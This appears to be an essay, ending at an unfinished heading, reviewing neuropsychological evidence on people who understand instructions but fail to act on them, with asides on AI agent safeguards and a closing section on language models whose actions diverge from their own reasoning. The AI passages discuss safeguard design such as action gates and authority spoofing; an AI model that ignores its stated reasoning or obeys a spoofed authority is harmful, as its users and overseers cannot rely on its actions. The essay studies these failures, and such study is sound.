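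Her words and movements differed most clearly when she had to raise her left hand on hearing "one" and her right hand on hearing "two". The experimenters first had her answer only in words, and she correctly said "left" or "right" eight times in a row. When they asked for the movements as well, she correctly said "right" but raised her left hand.

She had trouble when she had to convert a signal into a different action or perform several actions in sequence. She could not lay out draughts pieces in a repeating row of one black and two whites, even while looking at a written list of the colours. She managed it when the experimenters wrote "black" in black and "white" in white, because she could then match each piece to the colour of the word.

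Alexander Luria thought this happens because frontal damage breaks the control of action by words. In his account, young children first learn to act on other people's spoken instructions, and later on their own inner speech. *Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test is sensitive to right hemispheric frontal...* summarises the idea as a plan losing its regulatory influence on behaviour. The Moscow tests only partly support the emphasis on words, because the patient also failed when the experimenter showed her a sequence of movements instead of describing it. Luria and colleagues concluded that she had a more general difficulty carrying out complex instructions, which was most obvious with spoken ones.

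### Had she understood?

Repeating an instruction is weak evidence of understanding it, particularly in this patient, who often echoed what people said to her. For example, when someone asked where she worked, she began by repeating the question.

But she did more than echo. The experimenter said "When I tap once, you tap twice", and she later gave the rule back as "When you tap once, I tap twice", correctly swapping the pronouns. In a separate test, the experimenters laid out between two and twelve pieces of patterned paper and asked her to name each one and pick out the pattern they had told her to remember. She did this easily, however many papers there were. When another person deliberately broke a rule in front of her, she sometimes said he was wrong and showed the gesture he should have made.

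She also called some of his correct responses wrong, and the researchers treated that experiment as inconclusive. She could lose track of the rules, too. After several failures with the cross, she said that her job was to "show the cross". So she had probably understood the simple rules when she first heard them, but it is less certain that she still had the right rule in mind each time she broke it.

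The extent of the patient's brain damage is a larger problem for any theory based on her case. The remains of the tumour measured about seven centimetres by four, and the whole left hemisphere was swollen. She died a day after surgery. Luria and colleagues urge caution for this reason, although they also argue that widespread damage can reveal the effect of a local injury "in relief and caricature", because the rest of the brain can no longer compensate. That may be true, but frontal damage alone might never have produced such a dramatic effect.

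Canavan and colleagues made this objection in 1985, arguing that group studies of patients with focal frontal lesions do not reveal Luria's syndrome. Hans-Lukas Teuber had noticed something similar among war veterans. His *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions* (1972) concentrated on men with penetrating wounds, because tumours tend to also affect distant parts of the brain. For every such patient with obvious changes in behaviour, many others had only subtle ones, often detectable only with specially designed tests.

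The stroke study of Link's cube test offers Luria some support. In this test, which Luria favoured, the patient assembles 27 small cubes into a large one so that only painted faces show. The study linked disorganised attempts to damage in the right frontal lobe. But tackling a puzzle in a disorganised way is a much milder problem than saying "right" while raising the left hand, and the Moscow patient's tumour was on the left side of the brain.

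One clear case is enough to show that people can state an instruction and still fail to act on it. My reading of the dispute matters only for questions beyond that.

 The harder question is which damage causes it, and there a single patient with a massive tumour is a poor guide.

The case bears on whether making AI agents restate their instructions before acting would be a useful safeguard. The Moscow patient restated hers repeatedly, and it didn't help. Guiding her hand through the tap each time the cross appeared worked better. After a few repetitions she tapped unaided, but the effect disappeared as soon as another task intervened. An agent might respond differently, but a correct restatement should not count as evidence that the right action will follow.

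### Errors that change nothing

The same patient could often tell that something had gone wrong but could not correct it. After laying out a faulty row of draughts pieces, she said she had become confused, tried again, and made the same kind of mistake. When she raised a finger instead of a fist and the experimenter asked whether that was a fist, she faltered ("But ... that ...") and kept her finger raised.

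Luria and colleagues suspected that her errors did not register normally. A surprising or important event usually causes a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance and in the blood vessels. They told her that a shock would follow a sound, and then played the sound. Her body did not react until the shock arrived. The researchers suggested that this reaction may help signal a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. If so, she lacked a cue that other people use to correct themselves. The idea is plausible, but one patient is not enough to show that the missing reaction caused the uncorrected errors.

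Better evidence about error correction comes from the psychologist Brenda Milner, who tested patients in Montreal before and after surgeons removed part of their brains, often to treat epilepsy. *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) describes the card-sorting test she used. The patient places each card under one of four sample cards, matching it by colour, shape or number. The examiner doesn't reveal the rule and says only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The test ends after six such runs or 128 cards, whichever comes first.

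In a sorting test, patients who lost tissue from the upper and outer part of the frontal lobes completed an average of 3.3 runs before surgery and 1.4 afterwards, and their errors rose from 54.9 to 73.2. Patients with removals at the back of the brain barely changed, completing 4.5 runs before and 4.6 after. Frontal patients tend to keep sorting by the old rule even as the examiner keeps telling them they are wrong.

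This shows that a correction can fail to change behaviour, but the patient has to work out the new rule and may never do so. Milner's maze test comes closer to showing a failure to obey an understood command. The patient had to find a hidden path across a board of 100 nail heads, touching them one by one with a stylus. A loud click marked each wrong move, and the patient then had to go back to the previous nail head. Diagonal moves were against the rules. Frontal patients broke the rules far more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere, despite the clicks.

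In a drawing test, patients had to invent designs that did not depict anything. One frontal patient produced four similar designs in several minutes. When the examiner encouraged her to draw something different, she drew three stick figures.

Low general intelligence does not explain these results. The frontal patients in one of Milner's studies had average IQs of 115 or 108, depending on the side of the removal. Teuber compared wounded soldiers' scores on an army intelligence test before and after injury and found little loss in those with frontal wounds. But a patient who breaks a rule may have forgotten it, so the experimenter has to ask whether the patient remembers it.

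### Remembering a rule and not using it

*Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) defines goal neglect as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood". In its letter-monitoring task, pairs of letters and digits flash side by side, and participants read aloud only the letters on one side. Towards the end, a plus or minus sign shows which side to read from then on. Some participants carry on as if no sign had appeared, yet can explain afterwards what it meant.

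*Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* (Duncan, 1995) calls this kind of neglect characteristic of frontal patients. This neglect resembles trigger failures in the stop-signal task, where the stopping process never starts, but it can last for a whole task instead of a single trial.

Healthy people can also fail to carry out instructions they understand. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, taught 88 volunteers two tasks with five rules each. The rules told them which key to press for different displays of animals or shapes. Before starting, each volunteer had to say what response every rule required, and the experimenters corrected and questioned them again until every answer was right. The volunteers then had 2.3 seconds to respond to each display, and afterwards they had to state the rules again.

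A rule counted as neglected if a volunteer followed it on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. Volunteers neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule correctly at the end. People with no brain damage therefore remembered but neglected about 18% of the rules (28% × 65%).

Time pressure may explain some of this, since recalling a rule at leisure is easier than applying it in 2.3 seconds. But earlier experiments by the same group suggest that the number of rules also matters. People neglected a rule more often when the instructions had contained more rules, even if they knew the extra rules would not apply in the current block of trials. Duncan and colleagues think that people turn instructions into a kind of mental program, and that parts of a complicated program can be lost even when people still remember what the instructions said.

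The ability to follow the rules correlated at 0.57 with a test of fluid intelligence, which measures reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Leaving out the rules that people had forgotten did not change the correlation. This complicates the claim that frontal patients keep their intelligence. Standard IQ scores also depend on vocabulary and general knowledge, so a patient with a normal IQ could still have lost some of the ability to organise a new task.

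Not every study has found a close link between goal neglect and reasoning. In *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016) asked 18 people with brain injuries to play each of four simple computer games twice within five minutes. They completed an average of 5.9 of the eight games, whereas 12 healthy people tested later inside a scanner all scored the maximum. The patients' results correlated with their scores on two other tests of multitasking, but were almost unrelated to their scores on two reasoning tests. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Cullen and colleagues add that goal neglect can make ordinary tasks such as cooking a meal very difficult, even for people whose other abilities are largely intact.

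Goal neglect provides a reason unrelated to stopping for considering a separate action gate. An agent given forty instructions might fail to apply one that a checker given only that instruction would apply reliably. This would need to be tested in language models, since their limits may differ from ours.

### Using whatever is within reach

The failures described so far mostly involve instructions that have too little effect on a patient's actions. In utilization behaviour, which the French neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983, objects prompt patients to use them inappropriately. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews later research.

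In Lhermitte's procedure, the examiner showed the patient a useful object, such as a glass, and then brought it within reach of the patient's hand without explaining why. A healthy person would normally ask what to do with it, but patients with utilization behaviour took it and used it. Their actions could be skilful and complete, unlike the repetitive grasping that some brain injuries cause. A patient might carry out every step of hanging a picture, including measuring the wall.

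In 1989, Tim Shallice and colleagues criticised this procedure because handing someone a glass could look like an invitation to use it. They instead placed objects on the desk, but not directly in front of the patient, while the patient was busy with something else. Researchers now call the behaviour *incidental* if it occurs under these conditions and *induced* if it follows Lhermitte's procedure.

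Some patients respond to whole situations in this way. Lhermitte told two patients that his home was a museum, and they began to inspect the furniture and comment on the pictures. Another patient, a former teacher, entered a lecture room that had a board and pens and started to teach the doctors. A 37-year-old woman read aloud all the writing around her, from cards to magazines, but did not do what it said.

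The best-known explanation comes from Shallice and Donald Norman. According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Shallice wanted to understand frontal patients, while Norman was interested in everyday slips, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and arriving at the office. In their model, which covers both, each familiar action has a schema, a stored routine for carrying it out. Objects and surroundings activate schemas, which suppress one another until the strongest is selected. This competition is enough for routine behaviour.

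For new or ambiguous situations, the model adds a supervisory attentional system, which depends on the frontal lobes and can strengthen or weaken particular schemas. Suppose a doctor silently puts a glass and a jug of water in front of someone. The objects activate the schema for pouring a drink. In a healthy person, the supervisory system favours waiting or asking a question. If frontal damage has weakened that system, the person may pour the drink because nothing suppresses the schema strongly enough.

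Norman and Shallice's supervisor influences which of several competing actions is selected, but it does not then check that action and block it if necessary, as an action gate in an AI agent would. If their model is right, utilization behaviour is a failure of selection, and it provides no evidence that a healthy brain has a separate component with a binding veto. The model is also open to the objection about homunculi that Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers raised, because it still needs an explanation of how the supervisor determines which schema to favour.

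Chris Frith and colleagues proposed instead that the patient has lost track of any goal of their own. The brain normally compares an action with what the person is trying to achieve. Without a goal, an action prompted by an object will not seem wrong, which would explain why these patients show no surprise at what they do. A later study of a patient known as F.K. suggested that two problems can combine. F.K. gave too little priority to the goals of the task, and then could not hold back an unsuitable response once something had activated it.

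### Did the patients think someone had asked?

Patients with utilization behaviour commonly say that they wanted to do what they did. Others have explained that they took the object as a request to use it. If they did believe this, they misunderstood what the examiner wanted, and their ability to hold back may be intact. Their error would be closer to that of the restaurant managers who obeyed a caller posing as a police officer.

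Jérémy Besnard and colleagues have developed this into what they call the social hypothesis. They tested 60 patients: 30 with frontal damage, 20 with damage beneath the cortex and 10 with damage towards the back of the brain. Iaccarino and colleagues report that no patient used objects under the incidental procedure. Three of the 30 frontal patients did so when the examiner offered the object, and 12 did so under a new procedure, in which the examiner suddenly uncovered objects while the patient was describing everyday activities.

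These results fit the social hypothesis, since the behaviour disappeared when the objects did not look like an invitation. They also fit Norman and Shallice's model, in which a patient who is busy with another task already has a strong schema running. Theories based on inhibition have a harder time explaining why frontal patients who used objects or imitated the examiner did about as well on tests of executive control as those who didn't. The one exception was the time they took on the Stroop test, a standard test of inhibition in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, so the results do not completely separate the behaviour from problems with inhibition.

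*The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* lists utilization and imitation under disinhibition, alongside impulsiveness, loss of judgement and inappropriate social behaviour. The label may be convenient in a clinic, but it makes the causes of these signs seem more alike than the evidence warrants.

Estimates of how common utilization behaviour is vary widely. One study found it in 80% of patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and in none with Alzheimer's disease. Another found it in neither group. The patients in the first study had been ill for less time (2.5 years compared with 4.2) but scored lower on a general test of mental abilities. These differences might explain part of the gap. A third study reported the incidental form in 66% of patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which is hard to reconcile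 with Besnard's finding of no cases unless dementia and focal damage have quite different effects.

Researchers have reported the behaviour after damage to several parts of the frontal lobes, to the thalamus and to the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, so it does not indicate damage to one particular area. Lhermitte also found utilization or imitation behaviour in 18 patients with major depression.

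Besnard's results suggest refining the test that adds an irrelevant tool to an AI agent's list. An agent that uses the tool may have assumed that the developer listed it because they wanted it used. Engineers could compare that condition with one in which they explicitly tell the agent that the tool is there for another job. An agent that then stops using the tool had misjudged what the developer wanted, while one that keeps using it has a problem with selection.

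### Copying, and a hand that acts alone

Lhermitte's patients also copied an examiner's gestures without being asked, and some continued after the examiner told them to stop, which makes it harder to argue that they were trying to be helpful. Marcel Brass and colleagues later studied this tendency with a timed task in which people had to move one finger while watching a hand move the same finger or a different one. Patients with frontal damage had particular trouble when the movements differed.

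A patient with an alien hand objects to the hand's movements as they happen. *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* (McBride, Sumner and colleagues, 2013) describes a 72-year-old woman, SA, whose right hand grasped any object that came near it. She insisted that she was not willing these movements, and she could not prevent them. Her left hand behaved normally. She had great difficulty speaking, but she understood three-stage commands well.

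The researchers first tested whether objects prompted SA's right hand more strongly. She looked at pictures and squeezed a device with her left hand for kitchen utensils and her right for tools. The handle's direction was irrelevant to the task, but seeing a handle on one side tends to prepare the hand on that side. SA's right hand was 76 milliseconds faster when the handle pointed right than when it pointed left, compared with an average difference of 14 milliseconds in healthy older people. Her averages across both hands imply that her left hand showed almost no effect.

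The second experiment tested for the suppression that normally follows such a prompt. An arrow appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for SA to identify, and was then covered by a pattern of lines. A second, visible arrow showed her which hand to squeeze. In healthy people, a matching hidden arrow speeds up the response if the visible arrow follows almost at once. After a slightly longer interval, it slows the response, and many researchers take this as a sign that the brain has automatically suppressed the movement the hidden arrow prepared. SA's left hand showed this reversal by about 850 milliseconds after the hidden arrow, but her right hand was still responding faster to matching arrows at 1,050 milliseconds.

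SA applied the same understanding of the instructions to both hands, so poor comprehension can't explain why only one was impaired. The experiments are also the best evidence in this part of the literature for a real loss of inhibition. But the suppression that SA lacked is automatic and works on signals that people don't consciously see, which makes it very different from deciding not to obey a request.

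SA is also only one patient, and she did not have a focal frontal lesion. She had corticobasal syndrome, which gradually damages the cortex and basal ganglia, and her scans showed slightly more shrinkage in the parietal lobes than in the frontal lobes.

### Other gaps between knowing and doing

In several other disorders, people can't act on what they know. Zhang (2026), in *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown*, gives the example of someone with Parkinson's disease who can describe exactly how to stand up from a chair but remains seated. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may know that their hand-washing is irrational but be unable to resist it. Zhang proposes that turning knowledge into action always demands some control, and that behaviour breaks down when the demand exceeds the person's capacity. The paper contains no new data. Its two examples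 may also have little in common beyond a gap between knowledge and action, because the person with Parkinson's can't start a wanted action, while the person with obsessive-compulsive disorder can't prevent an unwanted one.

None of these people obeys whatever anyone tells them. The closest clinical sign is automatic obedience, which occurs in catatonia, a disturbance of movement and responsiveness that can accompany mood disorders, schizophrenia and various medical illnesses. In one bedside test, the examiner reaches into a pocket and asks the patient to put out their tongue so that the examiner can stick a pin in it, and a patient with automatic obedience puts out their tongue.

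This is nearly the reverse of the Moscow case, where a spoken command had too little effect on the patient's actions. Catatonia also doesn't require a frontal lesion. It often improves quickly with a sedative such as lorazepam, whereas the effects of a large tumour would not. The same patient may also resist every request at other times. Many people with catatonia barely speak, so the examiner often can't find out whether the patient understood the threat and obeyed anyway.

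## Are language comprehension and action control separate systems in the brain?

Patients who understand an instruction but don't follow it provide only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be patients who can't understand language but can still control their actions. Some people who have lost most of their language come close to this, but the best evidence about them concerns reasoning rather than the ability to withhold an action.

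### Two networks that lie side by side

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues distinguish two networks. The language network consists of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond to spoken, written and signed language. The multiple-demand network consists of frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The two networks lie next to each other in the frontal lobe, so a stroke or tumour there can easily damage both.

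The networks' exact positions also differ from person to person. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, used several tasks to locate the language network in 52 people. The areas found in the same person using two different tasks overlapped by 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.13 for two people doing the same task. A map averaged over many people will therefore blur the boundary between the networks.

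The participants read twelve-word sentences and lists of made-up words such as "gowled". In the easiest versions, they only had to press a button when a picture of a finger appeared at the end. In others they had to say whether a particular word had appeared, answer a question about the sentence, or judge whether its content was positive or negative.

Whatever the task, the language network responded several times more strongly to sentences than to made-up words. The multiple-demand network's response depended much more on the task, and was stronger when people had to remember or judge the sentences than when they only had to press a button. Gao and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly extracts information from the text, while the multiple-demand network works out the right response.

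The division isn't clean, though, because the language network was almost as informative about which task a person was doing as the multiple-demand network, which is thought to handle the task. The researchers also trained software to identify, from the brain activity of 21 participants, what each person was reading and which of three tasks they were doing. The software distinguished sentences from made-up words 69% of the time using the language network and 56% using the multiple-demand network (guessing would give 50%). It identified the task 40% of the time using the language network and 42% using the multiple-demand network (guessing would give 33%).

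Every version of the experiment also required a button press, so it could not show which network stops a press. *Language and thought are not the same thing* summarises evidence closer to that question. In healthy adults, language areas are strongly active when people understand a sentence, but not when they suppress a habitual response.

Understanding a sentence usually involves little activity in the multiple-demand network. According to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, when people are only listening, rare words and complicated grammar increase activity in the language network alone. The multiple-demand network also becomes more active when they have to answer questions, or when the speech is noisy or in an unfamiliar accent.

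### Damage to one network or the other

Brain scans can show that a network is active during a task without showing that the task depends on it. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, therefore studied 80 patients with lasting brain damage. They used maps of the two networks from healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage fell within each network. They also compared each patient's score on timed puzzles with the score expected from the patient's age and IQ before the damage, to estimate how far the patient's fluid intelligence had fallen.

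Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), but damage to the language network made no detectable difference (r = 0.04). Patients also had to name as many words as they could beginning with F, A or S. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, patients with more damage to the language network scored lower on this task (r = −0.28), but those with more damage to the multiple-demand network did not (r = 0.17).

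Woolgar and colleagues call this a double dissociation, and it is good evidence that the networks have different functions, but weaker evidence that comprehension and control are separate. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. Listing words that begin with F tests word production, not comprehension, and the study excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Solving puzzles is also a different ability from refraining from an action.

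*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a test of pattern puzzles. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, and damage on the right had a greater effect than damage on the left. The greater effect of right-sided damage fits the claim that reasoning doesn't depend on the language network, which is mostly on the left. But the finding that only frontal damage lowered scores fits less well with the idea that the parietal half of the multiple-demand network matters too.

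### Reasoning with very little language

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) describe two people with severe aphasia, aged 50 and 78, in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning...*. Both had extensive damage to the language areas and scored at or below chance on sentence comprehension. In one task, they saw a list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule by testing guesses on new lists. They also had to find the missing piece in patterns of shapes, and scored 25 and 26 out of 30. Kean and colleagues describe their performance on the logic tasks as intact.

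The same study scanned healthy people as they reasoned and found that their language networks responded little or not at all to the demands of reasoning. Working out a rule from examples engaged the multiple-demand network, but judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises engaged regions outside both networks. The multiple-demand network therefore does not account for all thinking that happens without language.

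Some people with severe aphasia can still understand words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, the most severe form, who could not name any pictures aloud but did well at matching words to pictures. People like this might understand "stop" or "don't" even if they can't follow a sentence.

Most people with severe aphasia also have other cognitive problems. Marinelli, Spaccavento and colleagues (2017), in *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia*, examined 189 patients an average of about four months after a stroke, using tests that required no speech. About a third had largely spared cognition, and 56% of that group scored normally on executive function and reasoning. Another quarter did very badly, averaging 7% on the same test. Patients who understood more language tended to do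 better on the tests overall, but even the least impaired group got fewer than half of the comprehension questions right.

In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) think that language helps people reason. They gave 81 people with left-sided strokes the card-sorting test that Brenda Milner used with frontal patients. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six possible runs, compared with 4.4 for those without it. All but one patient completed at least one run, so nearly all of them had understood what to do. The better a patient understood speech, the more runs they tended to complete (r = 0.46).

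The patients with aphasia also had much larger lesions, averaging 126 cubic centimetres compared with 35. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for lesion size, but not for how much of the lesion fell within the multiple-demand network. A large stroke in the left hemisphere could impair both language and card sorting by damaging neighbouring regions, even if neither ability relied on the other.

They also argue that the problem is specific to reasoning, but their data support this less well. Patients with aphasia scored 35% when arranging pictures into a story, compared with 61% for the other patients. When they only had to spot what was missing from a picture, the scores were 49% and 69%. Only the first difference was statistically significant after adjustment, but the gaps were similar, at 26 and 20 points. More of the patients with aphasia scored in the impaired range on the second test, which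 requires less reasoning.

Overall, I would expect language and reasoning to decline together after large strokes whether or not reasoning depends on language.

 The patients who reason well despite severe aphasia are much harder to explain if it does.

This applies to adults who had language before their injury. Baldo and colleagues also describe "Chelsea", a woman born deaf who had almost no exposure to language until she was 32. She solved every puzzle that required completing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. She had also missed schooling, so her case can't isolate the effect of language. Still, language may help build abilities that later survive without it.

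The evidence from aphasia leaves a gap, because reasoning about number lists is not the same as withholding an action. A stop-signal task could help fill this gap, since an experimenter could demonstrate it without words and the stop signal is only a tone. If people with severe aphasia stopped as quickly and reliably as healthy people of their age, the result would come much closer to showing that action control can remain intact when language comprehension is impaired.

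### Instructions can prepare a response before any practice

Separate systems can still influence each other. Suppose you read that you will soon have to press left for a cat and right for a dog. Before you try this, you do another task in which a dog appears at the edge of the screen while you are supposed to press left. The irrelevant dog may slow you down, because the instruction alone has linked dogs with pressing right.

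Psychologists have found effects like this in several experiments, but they are fragile. *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* cites work by Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran in which the effect disappeared when another task occupied people's working memory. Liefooghe and colleagues found that it usually doesn't occur when people only intend to memorise the rules for a later test. It also tends to disappear when people rarely have to carry out the instructed task and so gain little by preparing for it. Memory load has much less effect on rules that people have practised.

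These limits matter more here than the effect itself, because they suggest that a person can understand and remember an instruction without preparing to act on it. People who only memorise the rules usually don't show the effect, so the intention to carry out an instruction seems to make the difference.

Prohibitions can also affect behaviour without practice. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* (Baumann and Ruge, 2025) describes an experiment by Liefooghe and colleagues in which people read that they should not respond to certain stimuli. The rule interfered with a different task, where it was irrelevant, before anyone had applied it.

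Telling someone not to do something can also briefly prepare them to do it. Baumann and Ruge cite a study by Dudschig and Kaup that recorded people's brain activity as they responded to commands such as "not right". Activity in the motor cortex first shifted towards the right-hand response, but not enough to produce it, and then towards the left. Wirth and colleagues tracked people's finger movements and found that they were still drawn towards the forbidden response even after extensive practice.

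### Does understanding "not" use the brake?

Some researchers think the brain understands "not" partly using the mechanism that stops movements. If so, comprehension and action control share at least one component.

Manuel de Vega and colleagues tested this in *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* by combining reading with a go/no-go task. People read sentences such as "Now you will not cut the bread", and a circle above the verb signaled whether to press a key or hold back. Holding back normally strengthens theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, over the front of the head. When people had to hold back, these waves were weaker for negative sentences than for affirmative ones. One explanation is that understanding the negation was already using part of the brain's mechanism for stopping actions.

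In a 2018 study using the stop-signal task, Beltrán and colleagues found that people took longer to stop while reading negative sentences. But they analysed only 15 of their 28 participants, because the other 13 did the stopping task poorly. They also gave a stop signal on half of the trials, which encourages people to wait for it.

In *Is motor inhibition involved in the processing of sentential negation?*, Montalti, Calbi and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with changes meant to fix these problems. They used two-word Italian sentences, such as "I write" and "I don't write", and gave a stop signal on a third of trials. The 23 people in the final analysis took an average of 207 milliseconds to stop after a negative sentence and 201 after an affirmative one. Montalti and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, so they used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.02. A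 two-sided test would have given a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This counts as a replication, but a seven-millisecond difference in 23 people is weak support for a shared mechanism. The calculation also didn't account for trigger failures, in which the stop process never starts. If negative sentences took slightly more attention, people might miss the stop signal more often, and their stopping would look slower than it was. On ordinary trials, participants also missed more responses after negative sentences, 266 compared with 228. Montalti and colleagues interpret this as inhibition, but lapses of attention would explain it equally well.

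The electrical evidence is hard to interpret for another reason. De Vega's group found that negative sentences weakened a signal of inhibition, while Beltrán's group, using a different measure, found that they strengthened one when people stopped successfully. Both groups took their result as evidence that negation and stopping share a mechanism. The two signals may reflect different stages of stopping, but if a change in either direction can support the theory, researchers need to predict in advance which one they expect.

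*Negation and social avoidance in language recruits the right inferior frontal gyrus* reports that weak electrical stimulation over the right inferior frontal gyrus made people slower to read a verb from a negated sentence than one from an affirmative sentence. This suggests that the region contributes to understanding negation. It doesn't show that the region does so through inhibition, since its role in stopping actions is disputed.

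### Talking oneself through a task

Inner speech is another possible link between language and control. Baldo and colleagues cite experiments in which healthy people were worse at solving problems while repeating nonsense syllables. Tapping a rhythm disrupted them much less, so distraction alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Baldo and colleagues suggest that people silently talk to themselves to keep relevant information in mind, remind themselves what to do and check their progress. They acknowledge that some studies did not find this effect, and Kean and colleagues think the effect has other explanations.

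The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor lost her inner speech after a stroke on the left side of her brain. She described a "dramatic silence" in her head and said she could still think in pictures but no longer thought in the same way. Her account suggests that inner speech supports some kinds of thinking, though the stroke may have impaired her thinking in other ways.

Inner speech is probably helpful but not essential for sticking to a rule. The two people Kean and colleagues tested could work out rules despite having very little language, although nobody can be sure how much inner speech they retained. Being able to state a rule is also not enough to follow it, since Luria's patient could say the rule aloud and still make the wrong movement.

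### Obeying the bear and ignoring the dragon

None of these experiments requires people to judge whether a speaker has the right to give an instruction. The Bear/Dragon task, a game for young children, comes closer. An experimenter introduces a nice bear puppet and a naughty dragon puppet, and tells the child to do what the bear asks but not what the dragon asks. Both puppets give simple commands, such as "touch your nose", so the same words can require the child to move or stay still, depending on which puppet says them.

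*Parent Provision of Choice Is a Key Component of Autonomy Support* describes a version with four levels. At the first level, the experimenter holds the child's hands on the table whenever the dragon speaks. At the second, the child sits on their hands. At the third, the two puppets take turns, and at the fourth, the rules switch halfway through. Children move up a level if they get at least eight of ten commands right. Success at the first level is weak evidence of self-control, because the experimenter does most of the restraining.

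A low score is also hard to interpret. *How do the cognitive processes matter in the event-based preschoolers' prospective memory?* scores children from 0 to 5, according to how often they ignore the dragon. *Inhibitory processes in toddlers* also gives partial credit for incomplete or wrong movements. Neither score distinguishes a child who has forgotten the rule from one who remembers it but moves anyway. Only the second child would resemble Luria's patient. An experimenter could tell the two apart by asking the child, after each mistake, who had spoken and whether the child was supposed to obey.

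In Simon Says, the permission to act is part of the command. *Executive functioning and reading achievement in school* describes a Brazilian version in which children should copy the experimenter only when the command begins with "o mestre mandou" ("the master ordered"). The experimenter performs the action either way, so the children also have to resist copying. A child could succeed at Bear/Dragon by ignoring everything said in the dragon's voice, but in Simon Says they have to process the words to know whether to move.

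In the bear and dragon version of Simon Says, a child must follow the bear's commands and ignore the dragon's. A control system that received nothing from language could not do this. The brain seems to have distinct systems for language and control that exchange information. Language supplies the rule, and in Simon Says also the permission to move, while other processes determine whether the child moves. None of this evidence shows that the multiple-demand network can block actions. The basal ganglia, which release movements, seem more like a gate, but nothing suggests that they can tell the bear's commands from the dragon's.

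The exchange also leaves the control system vulnerable to false information. The dragon in Bear/Dragon never imitates the bear's voice, but if it did, a child with excellent self-control might obey it, just as the restaurant managers obeyed the hoaxer.

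## Do language models know a rule and still break it?

Language models sometimes work out the right action and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing–doing gap. This resembles Luria's patient, who said "right" while raising her left hand, but the strength of the comparison depends on how good the evidence is that the model knew the right action.

### Working out a rule and ignoring it

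*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game with a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. A player who settles early on a decent button may never find a better one.

A well-known strategy for such games, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every button a score and always presses the one with the highest. In its standard form,

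score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about, and untried buttons come before all others. Suppose that after ten presses, one button has averaged 0.5 over eight presses and another has averaged 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.26 and 1.82, so the player should press the second one again.

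The researchers told the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest score, which it did 87% of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, so the exact split is unclear, but the model did not act on its own calculation in most cases.

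Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the model wrote the calculation just before the choice, in the same output. Most of its errors came from avoiding buttons it hadn't tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could act on what it knew about familiar buttons. Avoiding unfamiliar ones didn't always reduce its reward much, either. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB, which spends much of such a short game exploring. A strong habit seems to have overridden the instruction, which is closer to the case of the patient who copied a tap than to a general inability to act on knowledge.

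Schmied and colleagues trained the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. Both lost less reward afterwards, and the smaller one tried 12% more of the buttons, though it still explored too little. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training on examples of UCB play worked better still, bringing the losses to about UCB's level. The 87% and 21% figures come from the 27-billion-parameter model, which the researchers did not train, so the experiments don't show how far training would close that gap.

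*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test on two smaller models, with three options. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, identified the best option on 13.7% of steps, which is worse than guessing, and then chose it 41.6% of the time. For a version trained to read scientific papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Most of the failures happened before the action, because the models rarely identified the best option.

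### Asking in a separate conversation

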